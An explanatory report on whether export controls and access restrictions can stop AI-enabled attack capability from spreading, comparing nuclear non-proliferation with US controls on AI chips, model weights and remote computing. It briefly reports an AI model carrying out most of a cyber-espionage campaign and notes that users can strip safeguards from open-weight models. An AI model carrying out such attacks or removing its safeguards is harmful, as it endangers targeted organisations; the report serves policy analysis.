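# Can export controls and access restrictions stop AI-enabled attack capability from spreading?

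## The claim and the terms it uses

Can export controls and access restrictions stop the spread of the ability to attack with artificial intelligence (AI)? An export control is a law that requires a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to a foreign country or person. An access restriction is a limit that a developer or government puts on who may use an AI model or which of its abilities they may use. Both are meant to prevent proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it.

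The term comes from nuclear policy, where controls on plutonium and enriched uranium have helped limit nuclear weapons to a few states. Writers on AI have borrowed it, sometimes expecting similar controls to have similar results. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes those rules as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for such chips. Since then the US government has also tried to control the models themselves.

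People who answer the question often have different cases in mind. One person might be thinking of a Chinese laboratory that wants to train the best model in the world, and another of a criminal gang that only needs a model good enough to break into a hospital's network. People also disagree about whether a six-month delay would count as success.

### Models, weights and the software around them

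An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a piece of code, and produces an output. Developers train it rather than write its rules by hand. They start with a network of simple processing units, feed it billions or trillions of examples, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections between the units when the network gets something wrong. Those strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's weights. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model.

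Training produces the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time somebody sends it a request. A single run costs very little by comparison.

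This difference in computing needs affects what a government has to look for when it enforces controls. It can look for very large purchases of chips if it wants to stop a rival from training a leading model, but it may have to find a single machine to stop somebody from running a model that already exists. However, newer "reasoning" systems use much more computing power while they work on a problem, and the largest published models need far more memory than a home computer has. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (mostly weights).

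With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through a hosted service, such as a website or a programming interface. Because each request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can add safeguards. It can train the model to refuse requests, filter what goes in and out, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. (In nuclear policy, "safeguards" means inspections and the accounting of material.) With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and change them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares the two approaches to a company either controlling your dealings with a helper or letting you take the helper home and do what you want with it.

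Open-weight does not mean fully open source, since developers who publish weights often keep the training data and code to themselves. But the weights are what matter for proliferation. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, and that users can remove the safeguards far more easily than they can with a closed model. Developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

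A model on its own only produces outputs. For it to break into a network, something has to run the commands it writes, show it the results and keep track of what it has already tried. An agent framework is the software that does this, giving the model tools, memory and a plan so that it can carry out long tasks with little human help. Bengio and colleagues call this software "scaffolding", and they call the combination of model and framework an AI agent. Frameworks complicate any attempt at control, because a better one can make an old model more useful to an attacker without any change to its weights. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner lists, among other risks, that somebody might find techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

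### Three kinds of AI-enabled attack

AI-enabled attack capability is the ability to carry out a harmful attack that AI makes possible, cheaper or less dependent on skill. The baseline is what the same attacker could do without AI. In cybersecurity, that baseline is already high. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that anyone can download them.

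The simplest case is an existing attack that becomes cheaper to carry out. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt by an AI model to attack a realistic, simulated company network cost about £65. At the time, the best public models got through more than half of the attack. For comparison, they cite an estimate that a human expert would need about twenty hours to get through a simulated corporate network that British and American government testers used in July. Lower costs mainly help people who could already attack, because they can now try more targets.

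AI can also enable attacks by people who previously lacked the skill. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release carried by AAP, reports that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires. Buyers don't need to know how to write malicious software, so the number of possible attackers grows, and the newcomers may have motives and targets that defenders have never had to consider.

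Some AI-enabled attacks are of a kind that nobody had managed before. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which its own model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory. They add that the attackers' tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that only the orchestration and the volume were new. The line between "new" and "cheaper" is therefore blurry, because a large enough fall in cost can produce an operation that no one would have paid people to carry out.

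The distinction between the three kinds matters because one control can affect them differently. If a developer withholds its strongest model, that might well prevent some new kind of attack while doing nothing about fraudulent emails, which older, freely available models write well. Likewise, a rise in the number of attacks is evidence about price and skill, but it is little evidence about whether attackers can do anything new.

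### What a government or company can withhold

A control point is a place in a supply chain where a few holders can be made to withhold something that others need. AI has four possible control points.

Of these, governments have worked on chips the longest. A small number of companies design and make the advanced chips used for AI, and they depend on a few suppliers of wafers, design software, optics and chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that US rules set performance thresholds for the chips they restrict and also cover chipmaking equipment, including ASML's. The US Commerce Department decides on the licences. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department's newest rule limits sales to third-party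 data centres in countries under arms embargo and sets licence requirements for five more countries. After a sale, the rules alone give the government no way to check where the chips end up or who rents time on them.

The developer holds a model's weights until it publishes them or somebody steals them. Governments can try to put weights under export control, as they do goods. In January 2025 the United States did so for the most advanced closed models, defined as those whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A new administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect. Otherwise, protecting the weights depends on the developer's own security. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists more speculative measures, such as models that run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be of little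 use elsewhere.

The company that runs a hosted model, which may be the developer or a cloud provider, controls who can use it. It can refuse a customer, or limit a sensitive capability to customers it has vetted, without any change in the law. A government can also restrict access, as the United States did in June 2026 when it required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models.

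The last candidate is physical material. Besides information, some attacks need physical inputs such as a pathogen, made-to-order DNA, laboratory equipment or drone parts. Manufacturers and suppliers of these items can screen orders and customers. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) argues that such inputs may remain scarce and governable after the models no longer are. A cyberattack involves far fewer physical inputs to control, since the attacker needs little beyond a computer and a connection.

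A person can support withholding one of these things without supporting withholding the rest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that his company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. He does want to keep powerful chips from certain parties and wants models to be rigorously tested before release.

### Three versions of the claim

"Export controls cannot stop the spread of AI" can mean at least three things:

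1. The futility claim: controls make no real difference, and attackers get the capability about as soon as they would have without them.
2. The delay claim: controls postpone the spread, perhaps by months and perhaps by years, but do not prevent it.
3. The states-only claim: controls can keep a rival state from leading in AI, but they do not stop small actors, such as criminal groups and individuals, from attacking with it.

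All three claims deny that containment can be permanent, so they are easy to confuse. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) states that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It leaves open how long circumvention would take, so the statement need not mean that controls are futile. Kapoor and Narayanan write that any non-proliferation regime for AI would face constant erosion but might buy a few months, which is a version of the delay claim with a short delay.

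The futility claim would be supported by attackers who rely on models and hardware that no control ever covered, and who do as well with them as they would with the restricted ones. A report that criminals are using AI does not establish the claim, because a control may have kept them from a better model or delayed their access to the one they have. The usual historical precedent is strong encryption, which the United States treated as a munition in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the knowledge spread anyway through academic publications and open-source software, and that the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Evidence against the claim would be an attacker who lost access to a model and found no equal substitute, or a dangerous ability that open-weight models continued to lack for years.

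The natural measure for the delay claim is the lag between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Some lag would exist without any government action, because companies keep their best models private for commercial reasons and their followers need time to catch up. A lag therefore supports the claim only if there is reason to think that controls lengthened it. If they didn't lengthen it, the futility claim gains support. If a capability stayed contained indefinitely, both claims would be wrong. The precedent is Cold War export controls, which American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes as having delayed the other side's technological development without preventing it from acquiring the technology. The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer".

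The states-only claim rests on Toner's distinction between two policy targets. One is the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, and the other is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Building a frontier model takes an enormous cluster of chips and keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. In Toner's example, export controls on chips are useless against someone who stacks eight processors in a basement, but they are a much more realistic way to limit who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

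The claim has two halves that need separate evidence. The half about states depends on whether a country under controls can train and run models as good as the leaders'. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that this half of the claim fails for China, because the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions on chips. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes the middle position that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. The narrowing gap is some evidence against the view that controls preserve a lead, but it does not show how wide the gap would have been without them.

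The half about small actors depends on facts such as what a gang can do with a downloaded model on hardware that export licensing doesn't cover, or with a rented account that nobody has yet shut down. This half of the claim would be weaker if the models a gang could get stayed too weak for serious attacks, or if running a capable one stayed so expensive that only states and large companies could afford it.

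## Why controls on nuclear material work, and where they have leaked

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a dangerous capability that governments have kept from spreading widely. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Eighty-one years after the first atomic bomb, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. No terrorist or other non-state group has built one. Some of the causes of this record may have no equivalent in AI, so anyone who hopes to repeat it there needs to know what they were.

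### How the system works

A state that wants a bomb has to obtain fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and then turn it into a weapon. Governments concentrate on the material because producing it requires large plants or gives off emissions that instruments can detect, whereas final assembly can take place in a small laboratory where outsiders are unlikely to see it (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). Monitors therefore treat production as both the step to constrain and the warning sign.

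The legal basis is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which came into force in 1970 and is published by the UN's disarmament office. The states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to give weapons to anyone or help others build them. All other members promise not to acquire weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and members that can help them with it promise to do so. Every member also promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

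The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members keep their commitments. A state without nuclear weapons signs an agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The plants keep accounts of the material, and the government reports every change in stock. Inspectors compare these accounts with what they find on site. They count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The agency also matches each shipment one country reports against the receipt another reports. In 2024 the IAEA applied these measures in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

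Inspectors need to know how large a loss of nuclear material would matter, so the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for material lost in the process. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of that isotope. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into weapon components. These estimates range from days to months and determine how quickly inspectors need to detect a loss.

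Because the material has weight, an inspector can audit it much as an accountant audits cash. The plant operator measures the stock at the start of a period, records everything that comes in or goes out, and measures the stock again at the end. The formula for any gap is:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the "material unaccounted for", PB is the beginning stock, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the ending stock. Suppose a plant begins with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. Its books should show 110 kilograms. If the operator finds only 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Plutonium does not disappear by itself on that scale, so the explanation must be a measurement error, a mistake in the books, material stuck in the equipment, or theft.

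Even for nuclear material, accounting has limits. A site that holds countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, should have no gap between its records and its measured stock, but a plant that handles powders and liquids will always have some gap because no measurement is exact. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. At 1 per cent, a plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium between stocktakings has an uncertainty of 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity. This is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

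Export rules supplement inspections of what a country already has by limiting what it can buy. Treaty members may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved will be under IAEA inspection. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, and the main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 48 members keep two common lists of goods, one for items made specifically for nuclear use and one for "dual-use" items that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as certain machine tools. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government writes them into its own law and decides on its own licences.

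### Where it has leaked

India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had no general right to examine their programmes. Failures among the treaty's members are more informative about how well the controls work.

Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its declared sites while it ran a large secret programme elsewhere with equipment bought abroad. According to Allison and Herzog, inspectors largely missed this programme until 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. They had been checking whether what Iraq declared was accurate, which told them little about what it had left out. In 1997 the IAEA's members adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that agree to it. Coverage is still partial. According to a 2026 European Union statement, the agency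 has concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and is still evaluating 63 others.

The most serious leak of technology came from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company. He took the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, along with designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. From the late 1980s he and a network of middlemen sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya, partly through front companies in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television early in 2004.

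The Khan case shows that export lists work badly against a seller who buys ordinary industrial parts from many small firms and hides the final customer. Khan could copy a drawing as often as he liked, but a customer still had to build thousands of precise machines, keep them running and supply them with uranium. Libya had paid for years and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program.

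North Korea got further. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 the IAEA's samples did not match what it had declared about its plutonium. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the agency has had no access since the country expelled its inspectors in 2009. Outsiders can still see a good deal of the country's nuclear work, but nobody has stopped it. In The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, puts the arsenal at a few dozen warheads and describes a probable new enrichment plant, which satellite images also showed. *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) reports that in November Grossi also confirmed the expansion of an older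 plant, which a specialist news service had spotted in September.

Iran is still a member, but its case shows that even precise accounting works only while the state lets inspectors in. Inspectors were visiting Iran's facilities almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed some of those facilities in June 2025. The agency's last figure for the stock of highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). In November 2026 the agency still could not locate the stock or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout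 of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. In September the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

### How much the controls explain

Allison and Herzog credit the non-proliferation regime with holding the number of nuclear states at nine. The small number does not prove that controls work, since many countries may never have wanted the bomb. Allison and Herzog also cite the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that proliferation depends on willingness as well as opportunity.

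Japan is the clearest case of a country that lacks nuclear weapons because it has not chosen to build them. It has an enrichment plant and keeps several tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, hundreds of times the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency considers may be enough for one bomb, so controls on material can't be what holds it back. Part of the reason is that the United States has promised to defend it. South Korea and Taiwan both pursued weapons during the Cold War and stopped under pressure from the United States, which also protected them. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them as its security situation and politics changed.

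These causes are hard to separate, partly because the same government was often responsible for several of them. An ally that tried to build a bomb risked losing both American protection and American reactor fuel. But some countries clearly wanted weapons and had no American security guarantee to lose. Iraq and Libya both had oil money and spent years trying to build a bomb, and both failed. Bombing and war interrupted Iraq's effort, so controls were not the only reason it failed, but the difficulty of producing the material gave other governments time to act. North Korea, poorer than either, succeeded after decades of work. The nuclear controls therefore seem to delay a determined state for a long time rather than stop it permanently.

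Non-state groups are a better test of whether controlling the material works, because nobody can offer a terrorist group a security guarantee. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, trained scientists and an interest in nuclear weapons. It bought a sheep station in Western Australia, partly in the hope of mining uranium there, but never came close to a bomb. Al-Qaeda also looked for nuclear material without success. Very few groups have made a serious attempt, so the evidence is limited. Still, a group without territory or industry has no realistic way to make fissile material. It would have to steal or buy it, and states guard it closely.

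The distinction matters for AI because far more actors want cyberattack tools than nuclear weapons. A criminal gang that lives by extortion can use a better tool every day, and no alliance would remove that demand. Any nuclear success that came from restraint or security guarantees will not carry over to such attackers.

### Five conditions for control

The nuclear case suggests five conditions under which withholding an input can stop a capability from spreading:

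1. The input is indispensable. An actor without it cannot carry out the attack in question, and no available substitute gives a comparable result.
2. Making it is hard. An actor whom every supplier refuses cannot produce it without money, time and skill that most would-be users lack.
3. Making or moving it is conspicuous. Production or transfer leaves signs that outsiders can detect early enough to respond before the actor has a usable capability.
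4. It cannot be copied. Each further unit costs roughly as much to make as the one before, and a holder who gives a unit away has one fewer.
5. Its few holders are willing to withhold it. The suppliers are few enough to act together, and they go on refusing unapproved buyers even when a sale would bring money or political advantage.

All five are matters of degree, and each can vary by actor. For example, fissile material is hard for North Korea to make and practically impossible for a terrorist cell.

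Fissile material fully meets the first condition, because a nuclear weapon cannot work without it. It does nearly as well on resistance to copying. Weapon designs and centrifuge drawings are information and have spread, but nobody can duplicate a kilogram of plutonium. This limits the damage when one supplier ignores the controls. Khan's sales helped three customers but brought no other country that wanted a bomb closer to having one. If one holder could supply the whole world by releasing a single copy, restraint by all the others would achieve very little.

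Nuclear programs are less sure to be noticed than they used to be. Allison and Herzog worry that 3D printing and AI models will let states make more of the equipment themselves, in smaller and less visible facilities, and with fewer experts. They point out that detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, as it did after Iraq and Khan, while commercial technology improves continuously. They present a simple model of the race between detection and concealment, which they say is a way to structure the problem, not a forecast. In the model, detection starts with a comfortable lead, but fast progress in the technologies that help concealment can erase it.

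Keeping holders of nuclear material willing to cooperate has always taken political work. Under the treaty that took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and many feel that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm. The treaty still has 191 members, but its five-yearly review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time running (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said at the conference that nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations regardless.

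### Who compares AI with nuclear material, and who rejects it

Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international AI agency on the scale of the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held up the IAEA as an example. These proposals are mostly for an inspectorate. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, also works out what AI's equivalent of fissile material would be.

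Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would control the most advanced AI chips. Members would refuse to export large quantities of them to any country that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety and security rules. He takes the mechanism from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restriction on exports to uninspected countries. A country that came into compliance could start buying again, so the agreement would reward compliance as well as penalise non-compliance. Belfield would begin with a registry that gives each chip an identity number and tracks it from factory to data centre, then add audits and perhaps security features on the chips themselves. He estimates that the registry could start with reports from only six companies.

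Belfield's case for the analogy rests mainly on the concentration of suppliers. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. These companies are in a handful of countries, all allied with the United States. The chips he has in mind make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls would leave nearly all ordinary computing unaffected. A buyer can't stockpile them for long, because each new generation makes the last one uncompetitive. In that respect, chips give a supplier more lasting leverage than uranium, which keeps indefinitely.

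Belfield also sets out the plan's weaknesses. Controls encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and methods that need less computing power. Excluded countries could resent the arrangement, as they resent the nuclear treaty's division of states into two classes, and China could take it as a further hostile act. The plan also assumes that progress at the frontier will keep requiring more and more computing power. Belfield accepts that his scenarios would be much less persuasive if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, removed that need.

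In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that AI and nuclear weapons both need finite physical inputs and that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models. But they think the similarities mostly end there. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border, whereas an openly released model cannot be recalled. They add that private companies dominate AI development, producing 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments produced two.

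Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between civilian and military use, which AI lacks. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and the United States has arrangements along these lines with nearly fifty countries. An AI model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a poison. Klyman and Piliero are right about AI, but the nuclear line is somewhat less clear than they suggest. France separates plutonium for civilian fuel, and the long dispute over Iran has been about a programme that Iran describes as peaceful. Inspectors have been needed because the same plant can serve both purposes.

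AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, disputes Belfield's central premise. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them, and argues that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for worse hardware. Belfield and the commentary agree on how concentrated the chip industry is today, but disagree about how long that will last and how much of AI's danger can be controlled through it.

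Much of the second disagreement comes from what each side compares to uranium. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the scarce input. This is a fair comparison for a country that wants to build a leading model. For somebody who wants to carry out an attack, a chip is closer to a centrifuge, because it is equipment for making the dangerous product, which is the model. A centrifuge plant has to enrich each kilogram of uranium separately, but once a data centre has trained a model, anyone who obtains the weights can copy them for almost nothing. Controls on chips still limit who can make a new model, but they do much less to stop the spread of one already in circulation.

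The AI Frontiers commentary adds that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually as its quality improves. This is usually an argument against the analogy, but it also means an AI control may still prevent some harm if it leaves an attacker with last year's model, whereas a nuclear control that lets one bomb through has failed badly. How much harm the AI control prevents depends on what last year's model can do.

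Enforcing nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think it was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. They see no such bottleneck for AI, so they expect a similar effort to achieve much less and to lead governments to control what companies and researchers may publish. They would rather put the effort into making likely targets more resilient.

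They also argue that the nuclear regime, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years, while each new digital technology would require another round of controls. The nuclear regime has been less settled than this suggests. Governments added the suppliers' group after India's test, the Additional Protocol after Iraq, and closer tracking of trade after Khan. But each repair was to controls on the same two materials, and no newly published method had made either material easier to produce.

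## Export controls on AI chips

Advanced chips resemble fissile material more than anything else an AI control could restrict. They are physical objects, so customs officers can count them, and a supplier who ships one no longer has it. Making them takes factories that cost billions of dollars. Using them in bulk is hard to hide because a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect from far away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the usual reasons for governing AI through computing power: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can refuse it to particular buyers, and regulators can measure it by counting operations.

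The market is also unusually concentrated. Before the controls, the American company Nvidia had 90 per cent of China's market for AI computing, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* by the research group Epoch AI. Rules on one company's products could therefore reach most of what Chinese developers were buying. Chinese replacements have been slow to arrive, partly because the machines that make such chips are also export-controlled. Huawei reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, but Epoch AI judged that supply too prone to defects and too scattered among developers to train frontier models.

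### How the US rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has run the controls since October 2022. Its list covers the chips under entry 3A090 and computers and servers that contain them under entry 4A090. BIS reviews some licence applications with a "presumption of denial" and others case by case.

BIS puts a chip on the list mainly because of how fast it does arithmetic. The agency's measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that people in this field use as a standard unit of computing power, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800, just under the TPP of the older A100.

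The first version of the rule applied only if a chip could also exchange data with other chips very quickly, because training a large model means linking thousands of them. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this was a mistake, since manufacturers could understate the connection speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Nvidia designed versions of its chips with slower connections for China. CSIS adds that the rule's designers underestimated how far a developer could get by combining many weaker chips.

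In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area. This catches small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale through third countries (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence even for chips sent to their offices elsewhere, which BIS repeated in guidance in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). The rules also cover chips made outside the United States if they depend on American technology.

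These core rules are still in force, but the US government has changed which chips it will license. In July 2025 it reversed a recent restriction and let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weaker chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The H200 has more memory than an H100 and the same arithmetic speed, which puts its TPP at more than three times the threshold. An applicant has to show, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait for their orders and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it sells in the United States. Nuclear suppliers also had commercial reasons to sell, but they did not usually revise their control lists every year or two.

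The most ambitious rule was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered model weights and set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It added entry 4E091 to the export list for the weights of closed models at or above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). BIS would refuse licences for these weights by default, except for transfers to eighteen partner countries and territories. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but left the older chip controls in place (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). It did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026. The rescission removed entry 4E091, so the export list no longer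 covers model weights as a class (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

The same November rule restricts remote access, meaning the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. It requires a licence to supply listed chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows that the data centre gives companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo more than 12 million TPP of computing power, roughly 750 H100s. An operator can't stay under the limit by splitting the work between sites it runs as one pool. If the operator of a foreign data centre won't identify its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew. The rule also adds a licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies.

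Operators that already provide such services need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Parts of the rule may still change, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS is taking public comments until 19 January. A court might also find that BIS lacks authority over remote access. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, since the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, but Congress has not passed the bill.

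### What the controls have achieved

Chinese developers have had less computing power than they wanted, and for several years the shortage showed most clearly when they ran finished models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, did very well on tests but ran so slowly that the company publicly acknowledged complaints. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported similar shortages elsewhere and said that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had delayed a release to avoid the same problem.

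There are now signs that the controls can slow training too. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the gap to grow to twelve months or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, November 2026). The person said that capacity inside China could not make up the difference, and estimated that the next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027.

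This is one anonymous person's account of a loss that was predicted but had not yet happened. It is consistent with other reports about Moonshot, though. The company has reportedly scrapped a US$150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia and has been looking for computing power to rent in Europe. If Chinese chips were an adequate substitute, it would have little reason to seek computing power abroad.

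Another Chinese developer, Z.AI (also called Zhipu), missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. This delay is harder to interpret because one source attributed it partly to American companies' measures against distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects those measures to soon slow the refinement of existing models, and limits on remote computing to have a major effect on the large first stage of training that a new flagship needs.

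Those who think the controls have failed usually point to the Chinese model Kimi K3. A week before its release in July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to reach the frontier. Early assessments in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* rated K3 about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but behind the best American models. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, took this result as a challenge to the assumption that computing power determines capability.

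Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed that a talented team had made up for much of the shortage, but also pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. K3 is therefore good evidence that the controls did not keep a Chinese company far behind while it could rent chips abroad, but weaker evidence of what that company could do without them. Kimi K4 should be a better test if the United States enforces the new rule.

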